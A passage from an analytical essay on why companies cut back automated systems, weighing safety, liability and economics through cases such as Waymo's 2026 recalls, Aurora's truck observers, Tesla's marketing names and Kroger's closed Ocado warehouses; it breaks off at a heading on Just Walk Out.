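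Comparing locations gives a similar result. In May Waymo stopped freeway service in Los Angeles and Miami, although its recall report lists incidents only in Phoenix and the Bay Area. The published accounts mention no order from any regulator. A fault in shared software would explain why Waymo stopped service in cities with no listed incidents. The November pause is weaker evidence, because it began on the day of California's order.

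Only the May pause has a documented end, which followed new software. Waymo appears to have ended the April restriction based on operational measures. The November pause has not ended.

The April restriction is the best evidence that Waymo's safety staff will cut service because of a hazard. By 20 April, Waymo was under no order to restrict service and there was apparently no viral video to respond to. Waymo also did not announce the restriction, so it can't have been meant to impress anyone at the time. The May pause is weaker evidence because the rider's post appeared on the day the committee acted. The April evidence also has a limitation, because it comes from an account Waymo wrote in June, when it had an interest in showing the regulator that it had been careful.

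Money doesn't explain the pattern well. Waymo was planning to reach one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to SFist, and freeways make long trips faster. It resumed freeway rides as soon as it thought it could, and had added them in Austin by November. Liability is harder to rule out, because any incursion could lead to a lawsuit. But a company worried only about lawsuits probably would not have put its cars back on freeways within six weeks.

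### Two faults and one remedy

Waymo's recall report attributed the Bay Area incidents to one or both of two faults: the car did not recognize that the lane was closed, even with the cones in view, or it prioritized avoiding another freeway hazard and drove through a gap in the cones. Waymo did not say what the other hazards were, though a line of braking cars might be one.

In Phoenix, Waymo reported only that the cars failed to recognise the ramp-closure signs. This could explain why its April measures did not prevent the May incidents. The Phoenix closures were planned, so better information about scheduled roadworks would help a car avoid them. That information would help much less when a car detects the cones but rates something else as more dangerous.

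The June software addressed both faults by improving the cars' recognition of construction zones and raising the priority of those zones relative to other hazards. The remedy also includes measures for cars that still enter a construction zone, such as lower speeds and more remote assistance. Waymo changed its operations as well, to better identify planned closures.

Waymo's remedy included more help for cars already inside a closure, so the company evidently expected some cars to keep getting in. That is sensible engineering, but it makes the autumn incidents harder to judge. The remedy has failed completely if a car enters a closed lane at 60 miles an hour and keeps going, but only partly if the car slows to a crawl and stops for advice. To tell which happened, an outsider would need each car's speed and a record of what the remote assistants did.

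Remote help may have contributed to the May incident. According to SFist, a second video posted by the rider showed a remote operator taking over before the car started driving through the construction zone. "Taking over" may be a loose description of ordinary remote assistance, in which a person advises and the car drives. If the report is right, a human was already involved, and more human help would not obviously have prevented the incident.

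### Why the flood restriction failed in Atlanta

In its flood recall report to NHTSA, Waymo wrote that the San Antonio car detected a flooded section that might be impassable, on a road with a 40 mph limit, and "proceeded at reduced speed". The defect was therefore in the cars' response, since they slowed for deep water when they should have stopped.

Waymo's restriction did not change that response. It only used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from higher-speed roads when flooding was likely. The company's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, when the final remedy was still to come.

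On 20 May, thirty days after the restriction began, heavy rain fell on Atlanta. An empty Waymo car entered a flooded road and sat there for about an hour before the company recovered it. Waymo said a handful of others were briefly stuck, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo told TechCrunch, according to Tolomia, that the roads flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo uses those alerts, among other signals, to prepare its fleet for bad weather.

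The restriction depended on a stand-in for the hazard. Waymo wanted its cars to avoid deep water, but a dispatcher or a map can't see the water on a particular street, so the company used signs that flooding was likely. When the rain came before the signs did, the cars were outside the conditions in which Waymo meant them to drive, and nothing in the weather controls could tell them so. From then on everything depended on how the cars themselves responded to water, which was the part that Waymo had not yet repaired. (The Atlanta road may also have been too slow to fall under the restriction, which covered only higher-speed roads. Waymo's explanation points to the missing alerts.)

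A restriction prevents incidents by reducing how often the cars meet a hazard, while a repair reduces the chance that they handle it badly. Suppose a fleet would meet 200 flooded roads a year and drive into half of them, causing 100 incidents. Keeping the cars away from 90 percent of those roads would leave 20 encounters and 10 incidents. A software repair that cut the chance of driving in from 50 percent to 5 percent would also leave 10 incidents, but from 200 encounters. Doing both would leave one incident.

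The example overstates the restriction's benefit because it assumes the 20 remaining floods are typical. In practice, they will tend to be sudden floods that no one forecast. Remote staff will have had no warning either, and several cars may drive into the same storm at once, as seems to have happened in Atlanta.

The change of 6 November may have failed in the same way. If Waymo reduced exposure by routing cars around the closures it knew about, they could still enter closures it didn't know about. This is a guess, because Wilkins does not report how the change worked, but it would explain why three cars entered coned-off lanes only three days later, on 9 November.

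A ban on all freeways is much more reliable, because freeways are fixed and mapped, and a car can check whether a ramp leads to one without recognising cones. A company can therefore promise with some confidence, as California requires, that its cars will stay within such a boundary. It is much harder to promise that they will stay on roads without deep water, because they would have to recognise deep water, which they can't do.

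Even a boundary on a map can fail in unusual situations. Hogan asks what happens if police direct a robotaxi onto a detour that leads to a highway it is not allowed to use. The car must then either disobey the police or leave its permitted area.

After flooding in Atlanta, Waymo resorted to a broader restriction and paused service across the whole city. It also paused service in Dallas and Houston ahead of forecast storms, and SFist reports a pause in San Antonio as well. Closing a city keeps the cars out of floods there if the forecast arrives before the rain, as it did in Dallas and Houston but not in Atlanta.

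### When Waymo changed the software instead

Waymo doesn't always restrict its cars when it finds a hazard. It did so in three of the six recalls below and relied on new software alone in the other three.

| Recall filed | Fault | Systems covered | What Waymo did first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | New software, about six months before the filing |
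| December 2025 | Driving on while a school bus's lights still flashed | 3,067 | New software |
| May 2026 | Entering flooded higher-speed roads | 3,791 | Cutback |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Cutback, then new software |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Software change to "reduce exposure", then cutback |
| November 2026 | Mishandling manual traffic control | 4,488 | New software |

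In the three cases without a cutback, Waymo had already installed the software fix when it filed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers only software older than a November 2024 release. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the traffic-control recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then lost sight of the officer, and that Waymo had completed that update on 6 November. In the three cases with a cutback, Waymo had no finished remedy when it first reported the defect.

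The school-bus case suggests that Waymo doesn't always restrict its cars when a repair isn't ready. In the first known incident, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The Field Safety Committee approved an urgent software change on 30 October, and the company installed it between 5 and 17 November. For about six weeks after the first incident, the cars had neither a repair nor, so far as the report to NHTSA shows, any restriction. Police issued 12 citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November.

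School buses run at predictable hours, so Waymo could have kept its cars off the relevant streets at those times. That would have cost it some morning and afternoon business, while the flood restriction cost it little on dry days. Waymo may also have judged the danger to be lower. It told the regulator that nobody had been hit and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

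Whatever the reason, the case shows that a serious hazard can exist for weeks without the operator restricting service. Outsiders should not infer from a lack of restrictions that the operator has found no hazard.

The school-bus fault also shows that software repairs can introduce new faults. Waymo's cars had long been programmed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The cars then began to classify themselves as blocking a stopped bus, and to drive on to let it pass. An improvement to one part of the software had changed how the cars ranked two goals, much as the freeway cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

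New software can therefore remove one fault and introduce another. An operator that closes a road to its vehicles is much less likely to introduce a new fault, but the old one remains. The software update also did not resolve the school-bus problem, since NHTSA has found that most of the incidents it is now examining happened after the update.

### A working process or an inadequate repair?

Waymo presents its recalls as evidence of care. In November a spokesperson, quoted by Wilkins, called them "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". A good deal of evidence supports this. The company's own monitoring found the first school-bus incident without a citation or complaint. Its committee met within a day of the worst freeway incidents in spring and took the cars off those roads before any regulator told it to. If a company never restricted its cars, its record would look cleaner, but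 its fleet would probably be more dangerous.

Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries from any of the freeway incursions. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* gives that result for the 13 in spring, and Claims Journal gives it for the 11 in the autumn recall. This is reassuring, but 24 incursions is a small sample. If each had a 12 percent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 24. Road workers on foot are most at risk, and a single collision could kill several of them.

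Waymo also points out that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, but that figure covers all roads, and the 13 spring incursions happened on freeways. Over the 38 days in which they occurred, 10,000 a day comes to about 380,000 encounters, or one incursion for every 29,000. If only one encounter in a hundred was on a freeway, the freeway rate was about one in 290. Waymo has the actual share of encounters that were on freeways and could publish it.

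The failures were also clustered. Twelve of the 13 spring incursions happened on two days, and the autumn ones include two groups of three. When one human driver misreads a set of cones, the next usually doesn't, but cars with the same software may all make the same mistake at the same closure until somebody intervenes. The Potter article quotes Waymo's description of the November episodes as "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with three cars entering one closure on the same day.

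The argument that the repair failed is that Waymo returned to freeways twice, after April's measures and after June's software, and its cars drove into closed lanes again each time. The DMV reached the same conclusion in November. Waymo had already issued six recalls by June, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

The June software seems to have helped, even though the problem recurred. The autumn recall lists no incidents before 1 October. If there were none, the cars went about 60 days after the reported return of Bay Area service without entering a closed lane. In spring, they had incidents on three days out of 38. At that rate, about five of the next 60 days would have had incidents. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the 38-day period begins and ends with an incident.

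The autumn total points the other way, because the 11 incursions in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November were only about 20 percent fewer per day than in spring. By then, Waymo had more cars and offered freeway service in one more city. If its cars were driving twice as many freeway miles as in spring, the rate per mile had fallen by about 60 percent, but if they were driving the same number, the repair had achieved little. Waymo has not published the mileage, so outsiders cannot tell how much the rate fell.

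The two readings are about different decisions. Waymo has judged well when to take cars off a road, at least in spring, but has judged poorly when they are ready to return. It put them back on freeways twice in 2026 and was wrong both times. In November it was also wrong about the smaller change it tried first. A quick pause is good evidence that the operator found a hazard and took it seriously, but a safety claim about freeway driving after a pause depends on the decision to return. The DMV's demand for proof before the cars go back is a better safeguard for that decision than another prompt withdrawal.

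## Is the cause liability? The observer in Aurora's trucks

Waymo restricted its cars after they drove into floodwater and through lines of cones. Aurora cited no incident when it put a person in the driver's seat of its driverless trucks on 16 May 2025. It said PACCAR, the parent company of Peterbilt and Kenworth, had asked it to do so.

If liability causes a cutback, the request should come from a party that could share the blame for a crash, such as a manufacturer, an insurer or a company's own lawyers. The cutback should also be limited to particular contracts or brands, because a manufacturer worried about liability can object only to the use of its own trucks. A weakness in rain, by contrast, affects every truck with the same sensors and software, whoever built it. The company may also change how it describes the system without changing how the system behaves, since a more careful label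 can reduce legal risk even if it prevents no crashes.

Each of these signs can mislead. A truck maker knows its brakes better than the software company that buys the truck, so its request may be a safety warning. Trucks of different brands have different parts. A misleading product name can be a hazard if it encourages drivers to stop watching the road.

### What Aurora changed in May 2025

Aurora's first driverless run was on 27 April 2025, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again*. On 1 May the company launched a regular service between Dallas and Houston for Uber Freight and Hirschbach Motor Lines, Trucking Dive reports. An observer rode in the back of the cab on trips where Aurora expected bad weather, which its software could not yet handle. The truck would pull over by itself, and the observer could then switch to manual driving and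 finish the trip.

Fifteen days after the launch, Aurora's chief executive announced the change in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025). He wrote that PACCAR had asked for somebody to sit behind the wheel because its base vehicle contained "certain prototype parts", which he did not name. He also wrote that Aurora was confident the person was not needed for safe operation, because its safety case drew on 2.7 million tests covering nearly 10,000 requirements. But PACCAR was a long-standing partner, and Aurora had "respected their request".

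Urmson described the change as moving the observer from the back seat to the front, which probably understates it. Observers had ridden on only some trips, and PACCAR apparently wanted somebody in the driver's seat on every trip. If so, Aurora also added a person to trips that previously had nobody aboard.

PACCAR declined to comment to Axios, so the only public account of its reason came from Aurora, which had an incentive to present the change as a courtesy to a partner. Aurora's shares had fallen nearly 25 percent in five trading sessions, and a co-founder had just left for General Motors. On 14 May, Bleecker Street Research, a short seller that profits when a share price falls, had suggested that Aurora and PACCAR disagreed about the timing of the launch.

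### Could the observer take the wheel?

Whether the observer could intervene matters a great deal, and the published accounts conflict. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reports that the person "will be able to intervene if needed". An Aurora spokesperson denied this in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025), saying that observers did not intervene while the system was driving and "could be in any seat".

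If a prototype steering part failed at 65 mph, an observer in the driver's seat could grab the wheel, but one in the back of the cab could do nothing in time. If Aurora's account is complete, though, the observer would leave the wheel alone, so moving that person forward would protect nobody from the faulty part. PACCAR's request would then make little sense as a safety measure, and reassurance or legal protection would explain it better. If the observer would take over in an emergency, the request makes sense as a safety measure, but the trucks have a human backup that Aurora says they don't have.

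The two companies may have expected different things from the same observer. The observers hold commercial driving licences, and a professional driver who feels the brakes fail will probably intervene, even if that isn't part of the job.

Aurora also has a commercial reason to insist that observers don't drive. Federal rules generally limit a truck driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a long rest, and a 1,000-mile run takes more than 15 hours at 65 mph. In Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026), a spokesperson says that observers don't have to follow the driving-time limits, because the Aurora system is responsible for all the driving. If the observer counted as a driver, a truck with only one observer would have to stop partway for that rest. The word "observer" is therefore weak evidence of what the person would do in an emergency.

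Other companies use the word "observer" differently. Kodiak, another developer of driverless trucks, says its trucks are completing the Dallas–Houston run without a safety observer taking control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Kodiak would have no reason to announce this if its observers could not take control.

### Whose evidence is it?

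Aurora's safety case is a weaker answer to PACCAR than it appears. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the company keeps separate safety cases for different vehicle platforms and uses, and works with established truck makers that have the expertise to supply the steering and braking. The argument that the whole truck is safe therefore depends partly on facts that PACCAR is better placed to know. The 2.7 million tests are a good reply if they exercised the prototype parts thoroughly, but not if most of them tested how the software responds to traffic.

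Aurora's spokesperson also told Heavy Duty Trucking that neither safety concerns nor a recently discovered technical issue had prompted the move. That makes a newly discovered problem an unlikely cause, but the companies could still have disagreed about a risk they both already knew about.

Some evidence suggests that the disagreement predated the launch. In the photographs Aurora supplied of its first driverless truck, somebody had removed or covered the Peterbilt logo. Nobody has explained why, but it suggests that at least one of the companies wanted to keep the brand out of the coverage. The parts were presumably also prototypes on 27 April, and the main known change by 16 May was the publicity. This only mildly favours liability or reputation as the explanation, because PACCAR may have raised a real safety objection in April and prevailed in May.

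A manufacturer can object to a truck over liability even if it thinks the truck is safer than one with a human driver. Suppose it makes $20,000 on each of 30 test trucks, or $600,000 in all. A 1 percent chance of a $100 million court judgment costs it $1 million on average, which is more than it earns from the trucks. It would want a person aboard if that made a crash or a judgment less likely. PACCAR's real figures are unknown, but it was interested in later sales. In a statement that Aurora passed to Heavy Duty Trucking, Paul Konasewich, who runs PACCAR's innovation centre, said "We're not here to do 100 or even a thousand" autonomous trucks. A bad crash in 2025 would have put those later sales at risk.

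Aurora's reason for putting an observer in the front seat is fairly clear, because it would have left the seat empty if PACCAR had not asked. PACCAR may have asked because of the parts, the legal risk, the brand or some mixture of them.

### The same route with another maker's trucks

Aurora soon looked for trucks that did not come with this condition. In an October 2025 shareholder letter, it announced a new fleet that would operate "without a partner-requested observer". It bought LT Series tractors made by International Motors and hired Roush Industries to fit them out. On 22 July 2026 it launched them between Dallas and Houston with no human needed in the cab, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026).

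Six days later, an analyst asked PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, about the company's autonomous trucks. He said, "We have no plans to take the driver out at this point in time" (Transport Topics, *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now*, 2026). PACCAR may regard the person Aurora calls an observer as a driver, though Feight was speaking about all of PACCAR's partners.

Whether Aurora needs a person aboard therefore varies with the truck's brand, as we would expect if liability were the cause. The route and the developer are the same in both cases, so a hazard on the Dallas–Houston road can't explain the difference. But the trucks differ in much more than brand.

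| | Peterbilt trucks, May 2025 | International trucks, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truck maker's role | Development partner | Sold the tractors to Aurora |
| Base vehicle | Contains prototype parts | Redundant systems installed by Roush |
| Aurora's hardware | First generation | Second generation |
| Aurora's software | Not yet validated for rain | Can drive in rain, fog and heavy wind |
| Safety case | Driverless case for Dallas–Houston | Closed for the new truck and hardware |
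| Person aboard | Observer in the driver's seat | None required; sometimes a roadside-assistance specialist in the back |

The second row is the hardest to rebut. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that Roush is installing redundant systems, which take over when a component fails. If PACCAR's prototype parts were also redundant systems, and Roush's are more mature, the hazard itself would differ by truck brand. Aurora also did not treat the change of brand as enough on its own to run without the observer. Heavy Duty Trucking reported earlier in 2026 that doing so depended on completing a safety case for the International trucks.

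The software is less of a problem for the comparison. In February 2026, five months before the new trucks entered service, Aurora told shareholders in a letter that its system could now drive in rain, fog and heavy wind. If PACCAR's concern had been the software, this improvement might have satisfied it, but Aurora still expected to remove the observer only by using the new fleet.

PACCAR and Aurora are still working out how to build a driverless truck on PACCAR's assembly lines, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). The prototype parts may well stay prototypes until that truck exists, which could explain why PACCAR's position lasted more than 14 months, a period that otherwise seems long for a problem with a few parts. If PACCAR still wants somebody in the driver's seat once production parts have replaced the prototypes, the reason it gave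 in 2025 can no longer explain the request.

The division by truck brand also has an exception. Atlas Energy Solutions runs Peterbilts with Kodiak's system and nobody in the cab, on private roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico. Either PACCAR's caution doesn't extend to every driverless truck it makes, or PACCAR can't control what Atlas does. The exception doesn't show whether the reason for the observer is safety or liability, because a private road has few strangers to hit, which reduces both the danger and the likely damages.

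Volvo, the other truck maker working with Aurora on factory-built trucks, also kept its safety drivers. It told Axios in 2025 that it would remove them only after evaluating "all factors", and it now plans to start driverless operations in early 2027. Both manufacturers were thus slower to remove safety drivers than Aurora, the software company. They have more to lose from a crash than Aurora does, and they also know more about the trucks.

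Kodiak, another of PACCAR's partners, could soon provide better evidence. It plans to remove its observer from the Dallas–Houston run by the end of 2026. If it does so in PACCAR trucks, something specific to Aurora's trucks probably explains the 2025 request. If it switches to another make first, the case for a brand line becomes much stronger.

Most of Aurora's trucks probably still have a person in front, because Urmson said on 29 July that only a handful of its 25 trucks were new Internationals. According to Lockridge, Aurora had driven nearly 440,000 "driverless" miles by the end of June. Almost all of those miles came after the observer moved forward, which limits what they can prove.

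### Why courts ignore later precautions

US courts have long dealt with a similar problem. Companies often make a product or workplace safer after somebody gets hurt, and a plaintiff may want to treat the change as an admission that the earlier arrangement was unsafe. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents this. If a later measure would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use it as proof that the defendant was negligent or otherwise to blame, that the product was defective or badly designed, or that it should have carried a warning.

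A court may admit the same evidence for other purposes, such as challenging a witness's credibility (impeachment). It may also admit the evidence to prove ownership, control, or the feasibility of a precaution, if the parties dispute that point. The committee notes to the rule give two examples from the 1960s. In one, a court let a plaintiff use Boeing's later redesign of an alternator shaft to show that a safer design had been possible. In the other, a court accepted a contractor's warning signs, put up after an accident, as evidence that the contractor controlled that part of the road.

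Suppose an Aurora truck had hit somebody on 10 May 2025. The victim could not have used the seat change of 16 May to prove that Aurora had been negligent. But if PACCAR had denied having any say in how the trucks operated, the victim might have used the change to show otherwise. The rule would not have applied if the crash had happened on 1 June, because it covers only measures taken after the injury.

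Texas, where Aurora launched, has almost the same rule in its state courts. *Rule 407* of the Texas Rules of Evidence also makes a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect admissible against the manufacturer to prove that defect. Aurora owned its Peterbilts, so if PACCAR had written to it that a part was defective, an injured person could have used the letter against PACCAR in court. That gives any truck maker a reason to say as little as possible, so PACCAR's silence is poor evidence of whether the parts were defective.

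The committee notes give two justifications for the federal rule. The first is that a precaution taken after an accident is consistent with nobody having been at fault, since people learn from those accidents too. As an English judge said in 1869, that "the world gets wiser as it gets older" does not mean it was foolish before. According to the notes, this justification alone would not be enough to exclude the evidence, because the inference to fault "is still a possible one". They give more weight to the second, which is that people should not have to fear that making something safer will count against them in court.

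Neither reason requires an outside analyst to ignore a cutback. An analyst doesn't award damages, and can judge how strongly a cutback suggests a hazard by comparing how likely the cutback would be if there were a hazard with how likely it would be if there were none.

For example, suppose an analyst thinks before the announcement that the prototype parts have a 30 percent chance of posing a serious hazard. The analyst also thinks PACCAR would ask for a person in the driver's seat 80 percent of the time if the parts were hazardous, and 40 percent of the time if they weren't, because it also worries about lawsuits. The request then raises the chance of a hazard from 30 to 46 percent. For Waymo's freeway driving in May 2026, suppose the analyst starts with the same 30 and 80 percent, but sees only a 5 percent chance that the company would leave the freeways if nothing were wrong. Leaving them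 raises the chance of a hazard to 87 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show why a cutback is weaker evidence of a hazard when a partner requests it for unclear reasons than when it follows an incident and loses the operator business.

Two of the courts' worries do apply here. The first is that operators will have more reason to hide cutbacks if journalists treat every one as a confession. The second is hindsight bias. *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters* (Chao and Santos, 2019) discusses the argument that Rule 407 protects jurors from it. An analyst who already knows that a person returned to the cab may also find the original launch more reckless than it looked at the time.

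### Tesla's names and Tesla's features

Tesla's change of marketing terms in California fits a legal cause much better. The system only assists the driver, but from May 2021 Tesla's marketing used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". On 16 December 2025, the California DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* that it had adopted a judge's finding that the two names were misleading. It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or have its licence to sell cars in the state suspended for 30 days.

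Tesla complied, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV began its case in 2023. The new name did not change how the cars drove, but it made clear that they needed supervision, which the safety claim had left out.

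Tesla did not accept that it had been wrong. On 13 February, the day before the deadline, it filed a complaint that the ruling "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes After California DMV, Suing Over False Advertising Decision*. It wants the right to use both names again, ArcaMax reports. A company that had concluded that the names were dangerous would be unlikely to ask for them back. (The DMV's own reason was partly safety, since it said that false claims about what a car can do endanger lives.)

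Tesla also stopped including Autosteer, which keeps a car centred in its lane, in new cars in the United States and Canada from 22 January 2026, CBT News reports. Buyers who wanted it had to pay $99 a month for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The DMV's order alone doesn't explain this change, because it concerned marketing in one state and didn't require Tesla to change any feature. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) notes that on 14 February, the DMV's deadline, Tesla also stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a one-off $8,000 and offered it only by subscription. Withdrawing Autosteer looks like a business decision that also happened to help Tesla with the regulator.

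### Who answers for Drive Pilot?

Liability seems even more likely to explain why Mercedes-Benz has left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class. Drive Pilot was a Level 3 system, which means that the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when alerted. WardsAuto describes the vehicle as assuming legal responsibility for driving in those conditions. A car can't pay damages, so in practice the risk shifts towards its maker. Mercedes-Benz is offering advanced driver assistance instead, so the driver is again responsible for watching the road.

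The direct evidence for liability is thin. Internet Info Agency (2026), a minor news site, lists carmakers' legal liability among several reasons but quotes nobody at the company. Mercedes-Benz representatives told WardsAuto that they had reassessed US regulation, which requires state-by-state certification, and the system's value to customers.

That value was limited. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Drivers bought the hardware, then paid $2,500 a year to use it. In Germany, Mercedes-Benz raised the top speed to 95 km/h (59 mph), but S&P Global (2026) says conditions and geography still constrained the system. BMW is also dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series, and its head of development said in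 March 2026 that demand was too low to make the technology profitable, S&P Global reports. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 system in 2025, citing high cost, the difficulty of validating it and limited consumer interest.

Mercedes-Benz's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of liability. Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) told its dealers that a software update issued in June 2025 made Drive Pilot available in more situations, including some construction zones. A company that wanted to escape responsibility for the driving would probably not have expanded the conditions in which it bore that responsibility. Mercedes-Benz is also developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, where a crash would do far more harm.

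Liability may still have added to the costs. A carmaker that takes legal responsibility for the driving has to validate the system more thoroughly and set money aside for claims, and those expenses are harder to justify when few customers pay for the feature. But Mercedes-Benz apparently still intends to accept that responsibility for a system meant for use at ordinary motorway speeds, so low demand was probably decisive.

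## Is the cause economics? Warehouse robots and checkout-free shops

Too few drivers paid for Drive Pilot to justify its cost, and a warehouse robot can fail in the same way even if it works well and hurts nobody. Its owner compares what the machine costs for each task with what a person would cost. The machine's cost has three parts:

> Cost per task = equipment cost per task + (human minutes per task × wage per minute) + cost of failures per task

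Equipment cost per task is the machine's yearly cost, including installation and maintenance, divided by the number of tasks it does in a year. The human minutes are the time people still spend helping, such as when a worker frees a jammed arm or staff take over difficult conversations from a customer-service agent. Failures include broken goods, wrong orders and injuries.

A hypothetical robot arm costs $60,000 and picks a million items from bins each year. It can't handle 2 percent of the items, and it leaves these exceptions to a person who spends a minute and a half on each and earns 40 cents a minute, or $24 an hour. A worker doing the whole job would need 15 seconds per pick.

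| Cost per pick, in cents | Equipment | Human minutes | Failures | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot, 2 percent exceptions | 6 | 1.2 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Robot, 8 percent exceptions | 6 | 4.8 | 1 | 11.8 |
| Robot, 2 percent exceptions, half as many picks | 12 | 1.2 | 1 | 14.2 |
| Worker | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

Now the warehouse starts stocking clothes in floppy plastic bags, and the exception rate rises from 2 to 8 percent. The robot costs more than the worker once the rate passes about 6 percent, so its owner has a good reason to remove it, even though it is no more dangerous than before.

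### What to look for

If economics is the cause, an owner with several sites should close the quietest ones first and keep the technology at the busy ones, because equipment cost per task rises as volume falls. Among sites with similar volume, safer ones should be as likely to close as riskier ones. The owner's accounts should also show a write-down, the loss a company records when an asset is worth less than its books state.

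The write-down is the weakest of these signs of an economic cause, since a company that closes a site because of a hazard has to write it down too. Complaints about poor returns are better evidence if they predate the closure. Comparing sites is impossible when none stay open because a company has abandoned a whole line of business, as General Motors did with robotaxis.

### Kroger closes three of eight

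In 2018 the American supermarket chain Kroger and the British company Ocado agreed to build the equivalent of 20 automated warehouses, where robots would assemble online grocery orders, according to AJ Bell's *Ocado shares tumble after Kroger closes three automated warehouses*. Seven years later Kroger had eight. On 18 November 2025 it announced that it would close three of them. Ocado Group's *Update on Kroger Partnership* (2025) lists these as Frederick in Maryland, Pleasant Prairie in Wisconsin and Groveland in Florida. The other five, in or near Cincinnati, Dallas, Atlanta, Denver and Detroit, would stay open. Transport Topics' *Ocado Gets $350 Million From Kroger for Warehouse Closures* reports that Kroger also dropped a planned site in Charlotte but kept one due to open in Phoenix in 2026.

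Kroger said plainly that its reason was financial. It expected about $2.6 billion in charges from the closures and from the automated network "not meeting financial expectations" (Kroger, 2025). It expected its changes to online shopping to add about $400 million to operating profit in 2026.

In September, two months before Kroger announced the closures, chief executive Ron Sargent told investors that stores were closer to customers in most places and could deliver faster and more cheaply, according to Transport Topics' *Kroger Closes 3 Automated Fulfillment Centers*. He said the automated sites did better in some densely populated areas with strong demand. Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive, told Grocery Dive that the company had put its centres outside cities, where too few people ordered and the vans had to drive too far. Low order volume raises the equipment cost per order, and longer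 drives take more of the drivers' time.

The payments to Ocado are also consistent with an economic cause. Kroger agreed to pay it $350 million, of which about $250 million was for the three closed sites. Ocado Group (2025) estimated that it would lose about $50 million in fees from those sites in its 2026 financial year. Kroger was therefore paying roughly five years of fees to stop using the robots there. That makes sense if the sites were also losing money on staff, buildings and delivery, or if the contract would have bound Kroger for much longer.

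The case fits the economic predictions well, including the prediction that the technology would survive. Chain Store Age reports that Kroger plans to try cheaper automation inside its busiest stores. The public learned of the closures at least six weeks before they took effect, so the disclosure lag was negative.

### Walmart's shelf scanners

Volume can't explain every economic cutback. Walmart used robots from Bossa Nova Robotics to photograph its shelves and look for missing or misplaced products. It hoped they would reduce labour costs and keep shelves full, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Walmart says inventory-tracking robots underperformed, ends contract*. The savings were never clear to outsiders. When the robots were in only 50 stores, Fortune (2018) noted that Walmart had not revealed whether they saved money.

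In January 2020 Walmart planned to put Bossa Nova's shelf-scanning robots in 1,000 of its 4,700 US stores, according to AI Business' *Walmart bins Bossa Nova shelf-scanning robots, enters Cruise autonomous delivery partnership*. It ended the contract that November, when the robots were in about 500 stores. Walmart said in a statement quoted by CBS News that it had learned a lot and was still testing other ways to track inventory, but it gave no reason for the decision. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that Walmart ended the contract because workers could get similar results.

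The pandemic led more customers to order online, so Walmart had more workers walking the aisles to collect groceries. Those workers could report an empty shelf in a few seconds. The robot's cost per shelf could have stayed the same while the cost of having workers check shelves fell sharply.

This also explains why Walmart removed the robots from every store at once. A company whose machines have too little work should remove them from its quietest sites first, but Walmart had extra workers in every store. The Robot Report suggested at the time that Walmart's reasoning might hold only while online orders were unusually high. Bossa Nova's chief executive, Sarjoun Skaff, said in Fierce Electronics' *Walmart fires store robots, but Bossa Nova remains bullish* that the hardware had "excelled" in more than 500 stores. He could be right, though he had an interest in defending it.

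The Journal's sources also mentioned concern about how shoppers reacted to the robots, which could have ranged from mild annoyance to fear of being run into. If shoppers were afraid, safety played a small part in the decision alongside economics.

### Just Walk Out

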